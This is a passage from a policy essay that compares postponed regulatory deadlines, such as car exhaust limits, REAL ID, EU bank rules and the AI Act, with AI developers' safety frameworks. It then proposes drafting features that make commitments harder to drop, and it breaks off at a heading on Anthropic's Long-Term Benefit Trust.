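In 1975, the main reason for delay was a new one. Hearings had shown that the converters produced sulfuric acid, the White House (1975) explained. This evidence about the safeguard itself would have been a reason to hesitate even if compliance had been free. Time's *Environment* reported that the full limits would have added $445 to the price of a car, but that the EPA's new head, Russell Train, did not mention the recession or energy when he announced the delay. President Ford then asked for much more time. According to the White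 House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975), he wanted Congress to hold the existing limits for five years, from 1977 to 1981.

In 1976 the car industry supported a filibuster that blocked a bill containing a further extension, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1977). It then faced the prospect of stopping its production lines in late summer 1977, when work on the 1978 models was to begin. Carmakers and the United Auto Workers together lobbied Congress for a bill that would have kept the 1977 limits for two more years and then allowed 9 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, almost three times the original limit. Their opponents could point to California, where a number of 1977 models had already met the stricter limits that a Senate committee wanted for 1979, according to a Senate fact sheet in the Congressional Record.

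Congress postponed the original hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the original carbon monoxide limit to 1981, but did not give the industry the weaker carbon monoxide limit. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, from MECA, the trade association for makers of emission controls, dates the carbon monoxide limit to 1983, probably because the EPA could waive it for some models in 1981 and 1982. Congress did relax the limit on the third pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and kept the original goal only as a research objective, according to Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*.

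New cars first met the amended standards in 1981, six years late for carbon monoxide. The delay harmed people in polluted cities, but the temporary limits prevented most of the harm.

### Grace periods for goods entering Northern Ireland

When the United Kingdom left the EU, the two sides agreed in the Northern Ireland Protocol that Northern Ireland would keep following EU rules on goods, so food arriving from Great Britain would need checks and paperwork. They also agreed on short grace periods, and the one for supermarkets was to end on 31 March 2021. According to The New European's *Government defends fresh violation of post-Brexit obligations*, supermarkets would then have needed an export health certificate for every shipment of animal products.

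On 3 March 2021 the UK unilaterally announced that the grace period would continue until 1 October. The minister, Lewis (2021), told Parliament in *Northern Ireland Update* that this was one of several "temporary operational steps to avoid disruptive cliff edges" and argued that businesses needed time to prepare. Fietta's *Spotlight on the UK's decision to extend grace periods* (2021) lists two other extensions in the same decision, for customs declarations on parcels and for plant health rules. RTÉ reported that businesses in Northern Ireland had been pressing for more time.

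The Protocol did not allow either side to extend a grace period alone. Article 16, a safeguard clause, covered serious difficulties, but the UK did not invoke it. Anthropic likewise did not use its own escape clause when it withdrew its pause commitment in 2026. The UK was able to act alone because its own officials ran the checks, and nobody else would ask for certificates if they didn't.

The EU called the extension illegal, according to Just Food's *UK's waiver extension to Irish Sea border checks deemed illegal by EU*. On 15 March the European Commission began legal action for breach of the agreement, but it suspended the case that July to allow talks. In September, less than a month before the new date, the UK announced that it would keep operating the Protocol "on the current basis", including the grace periods. The Cabinet Office's *Northern Ireland Update* (2021) promised reasonable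 notice of any change but set no new date. PoliticsHome's *Government poised to extend Northern Ireland grace periods* reported that the government had consulted Brussels beforehand and preferred an indefinite extension.

The Commission resumed its case in 2022, and the dispute ended with the Windsor Framework, a settlement announced on 27 February 2023. Under it, registered traders need much less paperwork for goods that will stay in Northern Ireland, while goods that may travel on into the EU face full checks. The Commission dropped its legal action. For most supermarket food, the requirements due in April 2021 never took effect, because the UK postponed them until the two sides had agreed on lighter ones.

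The UK spent two years in a legal dispute with its largest trading partner, and the EU had its own reasons to settle, including political instability in Northern Ireland. The outcome therefore gives developers only limited encouragement to break a promise first and negotiate afterwards. The EU also bore the risk of unchecked food reaching its market, and companies that had prepared for the certificates on time wasted some of their effort.

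### Bank capital rules that waited for the United States

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, drew up tougher rules on how much capital banks must hold against trading losses. These rules are called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). The committee cannot impose them, so each jurisdiction has to put them into its own law. The EU was due to apply them from 1 January 2025.

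EU legislators expected that other countries might not follow. In a law adopted in May 2024, they instructed the European Commission to monitor how those countries applied the rules, and allowed it to postpone or temporarily adjust the rules if others deviated significantly. According to the European Commission (2024), it was given this power because banks can easily sell trading services across borders, so a bank under stricter rules may lose business to one under looser rules.

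The Commission used the power almost at once. In July 2024 it moved the date to 1 January 2026, citing a significant risk of unfair competition because of delays in countries with many internationally active banks, according to the recitals of a later Commission act. American regulators had proposed their version in 2023 but had not adopted it. In June 2025 the European Commission (2025) cited further delays abroad and proposed postponing the date by another year, which moved it to 1 January 2027.

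That used up the two years of delay that the law allowed. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* reports that the European Commission turned to its other power in June 2026. The rules would start on 1 January 2027, but for the first three years a "multiplier" would offset the extra capital that some banks would otherwise need. The Commission sent the measure to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each had three months to object, extendable by another three.

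The limit on postponement worked as written, but the Commission could still get a similar result by changing what the rules required when they took effect, instead of postponing them again. It did so openly and for a fixed period, under a power that legislators had given it for that purpose.

Permanent changes may follow. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the Commission would start work on new rules later in the year to keep a level playing field with the United States. On 3 December, four weeks before the start date, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) was still describing what the final version would probably contain.

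Banks can calculate their trading capital with a standard formula or, if supervisors approve, with their own models, which are expensive to build. A bank has little reason to pay for a model designed around rules that may change in three years. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) found that the temporary relief had done little to encourage European banks to use their own models. The delay also creates a wider, less visible risk for whoever would bear the losses if a bank's trading went badly while it held too little capital.

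### Seventeen years of REAL ID

The REAL ID Act of 2005 set minimum security standards for American driving licences. After a deadline, federal agencies were to refuse licences that fell short, so travellers with no other accepted document would be unable to board domestic flights. States issue the licences, and several resisted because of cost or privacy concerns, according to WHYY's *REAL ID enforcement is delayed again to 2025*.

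No state met the first deadline, 11 May 2008, and all fifty received extensions, according to Racket News' *Timeline*. The REAL ID Act allowed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give more time to any state with an adequate justification, and set no limit on how much. Fox Business' *Homeland Security pushes back REAL ID deadline to 2025* lists the later deadlines as 2009, 2011, 2013, 2020, October 2021 and 3 May 2023. The move from 2020 to 2021 followed the start of the pandemic, when some states suspended licence renewals. DHS's *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2023) then moved the deadline to 7 May 2025.

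The states did prepare, but slowly. Fox News reports that in 2016, eight years after the first deadline, 23 states fully complied, 27 states and territories had extensions, and six had neither. It took until 2020 for all fifty states to issue compliant licences. DHS put the share of compliant cards at 43 per cent in 2021 and about 56 per cent in January 2024. At that pace, more than a third of cards would still have been non-compliant in May 2025.

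In a rule issued four months before the deadline, DHS (2025) wrote that because of the "history of REAL ID deadlines being extended", the public might expect further extensions. Such expectations can lead to another extension. Suppose, using invented figures, that getting a compliant card early costs a driver $50 in fees and lost time, and being turned away at an airport would cost $200. Getting the card early is then worthwhile only if the chance that the deadline will hold is at least one in four. After several extensions, many people would put the chance lower. But if they all wait, enforcement would strand millions of travellers, which gives officials a stronger reason to extend the deadline again. Expectations can be self-fulfilling in the same way in Obstfeld's model of devaluation.

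Some states seem to have responded more to a refusal than to the extensions. On 13 October 2016, with a 2018 deadline for air travel approaching, DHS denied five states more time. Oklahoma reversed its ban on REAL ID the following year, and at least six other states changed course in the same period. This account comes from the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns against the law and regards the reversals as a surrender, so it had no wish to show that deadlines work. Still, the timing alone doesn't prove that the refusals caused the reversals.

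DHS kept the date of 7 May 2025, but the January rule let agencies phase in enforcement, with full enforcement due by May 2027. Airports began applying the requirement that day, though travellers without a compliant card could usually still fly after extra identity checks. The reform came almost seventeen years after its first date, and without the strict refusal that the Act had described. The delays postponed whatever security the standards provide. They also hurt the states that had complied early, because for years their residents could use the new cards only where other people could still use old ones.

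### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school. These duties were to apply to most stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, had until 2 August 2027.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. It wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, with one latest date for stand-alone systems and another for systems built into products. Legislators preferred fixed dates. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, a delay of sixteen months, and Leaseurope (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.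 Leaseurope also gives August 2026 as the old date for both groups, but the Act had allowed those products until August 2027, so their delay is one year rather than two.

Neither Parliament nor the member states could make this change alone. Their talks failed on 29 April 2026 and succeeded on 7 May after nine hours, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the signing to 8 July and publication to 24 July. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun.

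Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendment's aim as cutting the regulatory burden and dealing with acknowledged implementation problems. Reopening the law to move its dates also let legislators change its content. According to AI Law Wiki, the amendment freed machinery makers from having to follow two sets of rules, after lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

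*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks welcomed the extra time, although from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. The delay did not cover the Act's separate duties on general-purpose models. It hurts applicants and borrowers, who must wait longer for protection against faulty systems, and companies that had paid to be ready by August 2026. It is still unknown whether the reform will take effect on its new dates.

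### What a clause does to a delay

| Reform | First due | Who moved it, and how | Later dates | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car exhaust limits | 1975 models | The EPA, under suspension clauses; Congress, by new laws | 1976, 1977, 1978, then 1980 and 1981 | In force since 1981, with a weaker limit for nitrogen oxides |
| Northern Ireland food checks | April 2021 | The UK, by announcement | October 2021, then none | Replaced by lighter rules under the 2023 settlement |
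| EU trading-book rules | 1 January 2025 | The Commission, under a clause allowing two years | 1 January 2026, then 2027 | Due in weeks, with planned relief for three years |
| REAL ID | 11 May 2008 | DHS, under a power with no time limit | Seven, ending on 7 May 2025 | Enforcement begun, but phased |
| EU high-risk AI duties | 2 August 2026 and 2027 | Parliament and the Council, by amending the law | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Not yet due |

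The 1970 suspension clause made the first delay of the exhaust limits harder to get and more useful, though it didn't keep the limits on schedule. The carmakers had to hand over test data, an independent academy gave its opinion, a court examined the EPA's reasoning, and the public got tighter limits for the extra year. The UK's announcement of March 2021 produced nothing comparable. The government gave its own reason and picked its own date, then dropped that date just as easily six months later.

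Limits on the length of a delay had a mixed effect. The EPA could not use the original clause twice for the same emission limits, and the Commission could not postpone its rules for a third year. Carmakers who wanted more time had to win votes in Congress, and in 1976 they failed. The Commission had an easier option, because the same law let it adjust the rules. A limit on postponement therefore achieves little if whoever is bound by it can reduce the requirements instead.

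DHS had no such limit, and its delays lasted longest. The comparison is imperfect because REAL ID needed the cooperation of fifty states and most American drivers, whereas a handful of carmakers could fit converters. During each year of delay for car exhausts, carmakers still had to meet limits much stricter than those of 1974, and California gave engineers and legislators evidence that the full limits were achievable. By contrast, a state that ignored REAL ID before 2018 lost very little by waiting.

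A new deadline is also more credible after one delay than after several. The D.C. Circuit tried to keep the first suspension from becoming a habit by insisting that the 1976 deadline was absolute, yet Congress moved it the following year. The AI Act has been delayed once, so companies have less reason to doubt the December 2027 deadline than drivers had to doubt the May 2025 one, although companies now know that legislators will move a deadline in the week before it takes effect.

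### Delays that point to a rival

The Commission's argument about American banks closely resembles OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals and Anthropic's case for withdrawing its pause commitment. The EU's clause was narrower than Anthropic's withdrawal because it allowed only temporary changes and legislators had written its condition before anyone used it.

Anyone could also check whether the condition had been met. American regulators publish their rules, so a European member of parliament could see that the United States had not adopted its version. Outsiders can rarely check an AI developer's claim that a rival's safeguards are weak.

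When a reform date depends on another party's action, that party controls the date, even if everyone can check whether the condition has been met. As long as American regulators waited, the Commission had grounds to wait, and the longer Europe waited, the less American banks risked by falling behind on the reform. If both sides would prefer to have the rules in force everywhere, this is an assurance game. The EU's two-year limit was meant to prevent indefinite waiting, but when it ran out, the Commission was still unwilling to apply the full rules before the United States did.

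The exhaust case suggests another danger in tying a company's obligations to what its rivals do, since the D.C. Circuit expected the slowest large company to set the limit for all. Anthropic's promise to delay if all its close rivals are careful has a similar weakness, because one careless rival would leave that condition unmet.

### Why a company's own policy is easier to move

In four of the five cases, the body that changed the date was not the one that had to meet the standard. Carmakers had to persuade the EPA and banks had to persuade the Commission, and they could fail. An AI developer that postpones its own safeguards doesn't need to persuade anyone else. The Northern Ireland case is the closest to this, since the UK moved a date for duties that it had accepted itself. But the UK had a treaty partner that could take it to court, and the public whom a developer's framework protects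 usually has no such right.

Legislatures also differ from companies in that disagreement tends to leave the old date in force. If the talks on the AI Act had failed again in May, the original duties would have applied in August, whether or not companies were ready. When Congress failed to pass a bill in 1976, carmakers faced a limit they said they could not meet. At a company, the executives and directors who want a change don't need anyone outside to agree, although Anthropic's long internal debate before version 3.0 shows that colleagues can slow them down.

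Governments also document changed dates better than AI developers do. They publish each new date, with a reason, in the Official Journal or the Federal Register, and the old text stays available, so it would be very hard for them to make an unannounced revision of the kind Zhu found in AI frameworks.

A regulator's delay also usually applies to every company in the market, so none gains a lead by being late. If one developer postpones its own safeguards, its rivals' commitments do not change. A rival that finished its safety work on time can then have paid to meet a standard that its competitor no longer has to meet, which is the disadvantage the court feared for Ford.

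## Dates that held, and how often companies keep dated pledges

Studying only postponed reforms cannot show what causes delay, because reforms that started on time may have had the same features. Two environmental rules allow a comparison. States limited the sulphur in ship fuel on the date they set in 2008, and brought forward their dates for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### The sulphur limit for ship fuel

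In 2008 the member states of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, agreed to limit the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.50 per cent from 1 January 2020. The limit from 2012 was 3.50 per cent. As IMO explains, the agreement also required a review, by 2018, of whether enough low-sulphur fuel would be available. If not, the states could defer the 0.50 per cent limit to 2025.

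The Dutch consultancy CE Delft predicted no shortage, according to Ship Technology. The states confirmed the 2020 date in IMO's *Resolution MEPC.280(70)* (2016), though some still doubted that refineries in their regions could respond in time. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, accepted the decision and said the change would have been equally challenging at either date, according to PortNews' *BIMCO responds to MEPC 70 decision on sulphur* (2016).

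This escape clause depended on a factual question that outside analysts studied. It offered only one later date, so nobody could use it to seek repeated extensions, as happened with REAL ID. The states settled the question more than three years before the deadline, which gave refiners and shipowners time to prepare. EU legislators, by contrast, moved the AI Act's dates at the last moment.

The sulphur date came under pressure again in October 2018. Three shipping associations, including BIMCO, joined the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama in proposing an "experience-building phase", in which the IMO would collect data on fuel problems and perhaps revise the rules. The Trump administration supported the proposal, according to Transport Topics' *IMO Rejects US-Backed Plan for Phased Start of Ship-Fuel Rules*, although BIMCO denied that it was a delay. Bangladesh separately proposed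 delaying a planned ban on carrying non-compliant fuel.

The states rejected both proposals. *What next as MEPC 73 rejects proposal*, from the marine fuel industry association IBIA, reports that the prevailing view was that the proposals would send the wrong signal. The open-ended phase also reminded people of the IMO's ballast water treaty, where a similar phase had accompanied a delay.

The states may in any case have left it too late to change the date. The carriage ban they adopted at that same meeting took effect sixteen months later, on 1 March 2020. If an amendment deferring the sulphur limit had taken as long, it would have come into force two months after the limit did. Kydland and Prescott had suggested slowing rule changes in much this way.

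The states could still have enforced the limit weakly, but the carriage ban made evasion harder. An inspector in port can't easily prove what a ship burned in mid-ocean, but under the ban it is a violation for a ship even to carry high-sulphur fuel for its own engines, unless it has a scrubber, a device that cleans its exhaust. IMO described the ban as a means of effective enforcement, particularly by port authorities.

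AOG Digital's *BIMCO Hails Carriage Ban* reports that BIMCO welcomed the outcome because the industry kept "a fixed implementation date". Delay would have hurt owners who had already prepared. A scrubber lets a ship keep burning cheaper high-sulphur fuel, so an owner who has paid for one gains an advantage only once competitors must buy cleaner fuel. National authorities had reported about 3,100 approved scrubbers by the end of 2020. Unlike Ford in the exhaust case, these owners had invested under a rule that would apply to their competitors on the same day.

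In its account of the first year, the IMO counted 55 reports of ships unable to find compliant fuel, out of more than 60,000 ships, and credited the limit with a 70 per cent cut in shipping's sulphur oxide emissions. The 55 reports show that compliant fuel was easy to find, but they don't measure how many ships secretly burned non-compliant fuel. The date clearly held, but most of the evidence on compliance comes from the organisation responsible for the rule.

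The IMO does not always keep to its timetables. At the meeting that confirmed the sulphur date, states were also considering a proposal to give some ships longer to meet the ballast water standard, as IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC), 70th session, 24-28 October 2016* (2016) records. The organisation later voted 57 to 49 to postpone for a year its decision on the Net-Zero Framework for greenhouse gases, according to The Maritime Executive. The sulphur date probably held largely because the analysts expected enough fuel. If they had predicted a shortage, the same clause could have moved the limit to 2025.

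### The ozone schedule

In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in January 1989. It first controlled some chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Developed countries were to halve their CFC production and consumption by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties decided to end both by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. They also added other chemicals both times, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

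Changing the schedule was fairly easy. The parties can adjust the dates for a chemical the treaty already covers by a decision at one of their meetings, and governments need to ratify an amendment only when it adds a new chemical. Easy amendment lets a developer escape its promise, but here it allowed states to tighten theirs, because no state could rewrite the schedule alone. The parties decided by consensus, so any party that wanted to keep a strict date could resist a looser one. They had worked this way for almost 40 years when, in July 2026, UNEP, the UN's environment programme, recorded a warning that a contested committee seat might force their first vote.

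The treaty also made it costly to stay outside. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) lists control of trade with non-parties among the subjects of its articles, and these restrictions cover the controlled chemicals. If the parties stop buying from an outside country that exports $100 million of CFCs a year, it loses $20 million if they account for 20 per cent of its market and $90 million if they account for 90 per cent. Each new member gives the remaining outsiders a stronger reason to join. The Protocol now has 198 parties. An AI developer that pauses alone has the opposite problem, because it loses more ground as more of its rivals carry on.

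The treaty gave developing countries a grace period during which they could increase their use of the chemicals before their own commitments began (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). In 1990 the parties also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays these countries' extra compliance costs. Donors refill it every three years, and it had provided over $3 billion by 2014, according to UNEP. A government has less reason to postpone if someone else pays for it to comply on time.

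Regular technical reviews helped the parties see which dates were feasible. A panel of experts assesses substitutes for the chemicals and estimates how much money the fund needs. It also advises on exemptions, such as those for critical uses of the pesticide methyl bromide. An exemption lets a farmer without an alternative keep using the chemical while the general date stays in force. Since 1992, a separate committee has examined possible breaches and recommended ways to restore compliance.

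Even this treaty does not rule out postponement. In late 2024, the parties' agenda included a possible deferral for one group of developing countries (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024). Trade restrictions, money, expert review and new substitutes also all worked together, so the Protocol's record cannot show which mattered most. If chemical companies had found no substitutes for CFCs, governments might have resisted the earlier dates despite the trade restrictions.

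### What happened to 1,041 corporate targets

Both of those dates were set by law. Voluntary corporate climate targets are closer to AI developers' promises, because each company sets its own and can drop them. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traces what happened to targets that ended in 2020, using companies' answers to surveys by CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data.

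The sample included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80 per cent of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. Its 1,041 companies produced about 5 per cent of annual global emissions, and their targets called for an average cut of about 24 per cent.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | Reported meeting a target, with no failed target |
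| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | Reported in 2021 that at least one target was unmet |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | Stopped reporting on an unmet target before 2021, with no achieved or failed target |

Finnair's 2020 climate goal did not appear in that year's financial statements, which instead had new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

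A target that disappeared wasn't necessarily missed, since some companies replaced theirs with more ambitious goals for later years. Jiang and colleagues could compare some companies' later emissions with the targets they had dropped, and 63.2 per cent of those companies would have missed them. If that share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 202 would have missed. Adding the 88 acknowledged failures gives 290, so about 72 per cent of the sample would have met their targets, including some that never reported doing so.

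The true figure could be lower. Companies report their own data to CDP, and the study left out those that had stopped answering CDP's surveys. A company that met one target and quietly dropped another counts as achieving its goal. The pandemic may have affected results in either direction, but only 15 per cent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so it cannot explain most of them.

### How the press and investors reacted

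Only 3 of the 88 failures received press coverage, and the researchers found no coverage of any disappearance. They found 78 sustainability reports from the companies that failed. In 26 of these, the company acknowledged the shortfall, and only 16 used plain words such as "missed". Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, all announcing success.

The researchers found no significant reaction to failure in share prices or trading volumes around the dates when results came out. They also found no significant fall in media sentiment or environmental ratings and no increase in shareholder proposals. Only 88 companies had missed their targets, so a small effect could have gone undetected. But announcing the targets had brought better media sentiment and higher environmental ratings, although it did not noticeably move share prices. The companies received these benefits years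 before anyone could tell whether they would meet their targets, much as Larkfield gets goodwill for promising a pause before the promise falls due.

Publicity may have consequences for companies that fail to keep a pledge. The three failures that made the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. Around the time the articles about Kraft Heinz and FedEx appeared, their shares did about 5.8 and 4.2 per cent worse than expected, respectively, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are weak evidence. All three companies had also admitted the failure in their own reports, and if the press covers only admitted failures, a company is better off not reporting one.

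Stricter oversight can have a similar effect. In countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, fewer companies achieved their targets and more dropped them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under greater pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to be seen missing it. They also suggest another explanation, that companies in other countries may report their achievements less accurately.

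### Why well-known cases mislead

The climate study can give a rate because it started with every target in its data that met its criteria. A list of well-known reforms cannot, because people write about a postponed deadline when somebody objects to the delay, while a rule that begins on time soon stops being news. Suppose 80 of 100 reforms start on time and 20 are late, and writers cover 4 of the punctual ones and 12 of the late ones. Someone who read all the coverage would conclude that three-quarters of reforms are late, when the real share is one-fifth.

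The sulphur limit and the Montreal Protocol are a biased sample in the other direction, because people remember them as successes. Comparing them with postponed reforms may help explain why dates hold, but it can't show how often they do.

A rate calculated from a full sample can also be skewed by selection, because companies choose which promises to make. Those with 2020 targets already had better environmental performance than other companies that reported to CDP, and they may have preferred targets they expected to reach anyway. If 70 per cent of targets were easy and companies met 75 per cent of those but only 28 per cent of the hard ones, the overall rate would still be about 61 per cent.

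Jiang and colleagues found that more ambitious targets were not more likely to fail, which is some evidence against this. But ambition here means the size of the promised cut, and the same cut can cost a steelmaker far more than a bank. Energy and materials companies had the lowest achievement rates, while health care and finance companies had some of the highest.

### What carries over to AI frameworks

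In the climate study, corporate targets that disappeared outnumbered those that companies admitted missing by more than three to one. Counting only the deadlines that AI developers visibly miss may therefore overlook most of the promises that lapse. Zhu's finding that developers fail to identify many of their changes supports this concern, although Anthropic's log of closed Roadmap goals shows that a developer can make such lapses easy to find.

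The study also suggests that companies keep many promises even when there is no visible penalty for breaking them. Saving energy cuts costs, and managers may care about a goal for its own sake. An AI developer may likewise publish reports on time because its staff find the deadline useful. These cases provide little evidence about whether companies would keep promises that seriously damage their business.

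The 61 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a developer will keep a pause commitment. Companies can cut emissions gradually over several years and measure the result in tonnes, whereas a developer may have to stop work suddenly, in a close race, because of a threshold that it interprets itself. The Seoul signatories' record is no better as a guide, since they only had to produce a document. The leading AI developers also attract far more scrutiny than most of the 1,041 companies, so their missed dates are more likely to make the news.

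The two treaties offer even less basis for predicting what a company will do under a policy it can edit itself. They do show that commitments can change often without becoming weaker. The Montreal parties made their dates stricter as they learned more, whereas most of the changes Zhu found to existing AI commitments weakened them.

As in the sulphur review, outside experts could also assess, before a required safeguard is due, whether developers can have it ready in time. In early 2026 they would probably have said no for the strongest protection against state-backed thieves, which RAND reportedly considered impossible. A clause like the IMO's would then have allowed a delay. But unlike shipowners waiting for cleaner fuel, AI developers would have been building more dangerous models in the meantime.

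## Drafting features that make a commitment harder to drop

The IMO's fuel clause set in advance what states would review, by when, and the only later date they could choose. An AI developer can write similar terms into its own framework, even without treaty partners to hold it to them. In the keep-or-break calculation, good drafting can make a breach easier to detect (raising *p*), make a pause less burdensome (lowering *C*) or make the text harder to change (raising *A*). It can do little to raise the penalty *F*, which mostly has to come from outside the company.

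### A trigger that outsiders can read

A measurable trigger takes effect at a set number, such as a test score or an amount of computing power, so readers who know the figure don't have to rely on the developer's opinion. Anthropic's old rule had such a trigger, fourfold growth in effective compute, although only Anthropic could measure it. Outsiders could more easily check xAI's limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. Both companies removed these numbers in 2026.

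A precise trigger can also measure the wrong thing. The first version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Any model that reached it would automatically need stronger safeguards. Anthropic later decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. In October 2024 it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more tests and faster preparation. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

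One solution is to use a test score to trigger the developer's duty to make a finding, and leave the finding itself to judgement. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, could promise that within 30 days of a model scoring above 60 per cent on a named test, it will publish its view on whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the test turns out to be poor, Larkfield will have written an unnecessary report, but it won't have paused unnecessarily. The promise still fails if Larkfield doesn't test its models thoroughly or leaves one out, so an outsider should run the test.

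### A consequence that follows unless someone acts

If safeguards apply by default, a manager who wants to avoid them has to produce evidence and sign a decision. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards under such a rule in May 2025, although it had not shown that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous. Anthropic's research threshold has had no such default since February 2026, so failing to reach a decision no longer triggers stronger safeguards.

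Managers can delay a default if they control when it begins. Version 2.2 let executives keep ordering new rounds of tests, and a 30-day limit would have prevented this.

A default can also be too severe to be credible. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the EPA would ever shut down the car industry, and outsiders had similar reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its old promise to delete a model's weights if other measures failed. Managers are more likely to accept a default they could tolerate for some weeks, such as a ban on larger training runs.

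### Warnings and milestones before the due date

A buffer is a gap between a warning level and the threshold. It gives a developer time to build safeguards, so it should cover all the progress the developer expects to make while building them. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and the safeguards take *s* years to build, the buffer has to cover a factor of *g*ˢ.

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in computing power. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example, that buffer lasts almost ten months (ln 6 / ln 9, or 0.82 years). If the pace of progress doubles, to 81-fold growth a year, it lasts less than five months. A buffer stated in computing power therefore gives the least warning when progress is fastest, and a developer could avoid this by stating the buffer in months.

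That would require a forecast, which the developer may be unable to make. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observations and rough predictions, and it warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary. Its current policy has no warning level below the research threshold, though Anthropic says there that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties.

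In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites this report as a sign that models were approaching developers' risk thresholds, and argues that people outside the companies should help to set those thresholds. A company can announce an alert fairly easily because it isn't declaring that a model has crossed the risk threshold itself. For the same reason, an alert achieves little unless the framework requires the company to act on it, for example by starting work on the next safeguards.

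Intermediate milestones divide a large promise into smaller ones, as Schelling suggested for the two Red Cross donors. Outsiders can then see early that work is behind schedule, while catching up is still easy. Anthropic set a good milestone for its goal of automating the search for ways around its safeguards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company said in February it would compare the system with everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. It later ran the comparison against bounties held between 20 April and 11 September. OpenAI's promise of computing power for superalignment did not include yearly amounts, so the public had nothing to check until the team's leaders resigned.

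Milestones fail when a developer meets the easy ones and postpones the difficult safeguard. Anthropic promises only to "strive to avoid" making its Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Larkfield could go further and postpone its next large training run by one day for every day that a security milestone is late. Each added day would matter little, so managers would have less reason to fight the rule, but a milestone that was six months late would delay the run by six months.

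### Escape clauses with a price

Drafters can make an escape clause harder to use by requiring public notice, which gives others time to object; publication, which ensures that the departure is detected; or outside approval, which lets someone else refuse. OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals requires publication. Anthropic requires approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a comparison with rivals "plays a major role" in a decision to proceed.

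The wording of such a condition can let a developer avoid scrutiny. Anthropic's policy does not name anyone outside management to decide whether a comparison with competitors played a major or minor role. A clearer rule would require approval whenever a Risk Report cites competitors to justify going ahead. The board and the Trust would then have to review some trivial cases, but managers could no longer avoid that review by calling the comparison minor.

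A clause should also expire, as the EPA's one-year suspension did, so that a developer wanting more time must make its case again.

None of this helps if a developer can avoid the clause more cheaply by amending the framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

### Rules for changing the rules

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it can announce a weaker commitment and apply it on the same day.

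A waiting period would make a commitment harder to amend, especially when managers are in a hurry. If Anthropic had promised in 2024 that any change weakening a safeguard would take effect 90 days after publication, the insider exclusion of 14 May 2025 would have started on 12 August. Claude Opus 4 would have needed to meet the older, stricter standard for almost twelve weeks after its release. Changes that strengthen a commitment need no waiting period.

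A developer could also promise not to weaken a threshold while a model is near it. Such a freeze would probably have applied in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after reporting that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed it. But the developer might avoid finding that a model was near. A model could also stay near a threshold for years, so a freeze with no exceptions might keep a mistaken threshold in place indefinitely. The framework can limit both problems by starting the freeze when a model reaches a measured warning level and letting an independent body lift it.

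All these rules must also protect themselves. Otherwise managers could repeal the waiting period one day and weaken the safeguard the next.

### What Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

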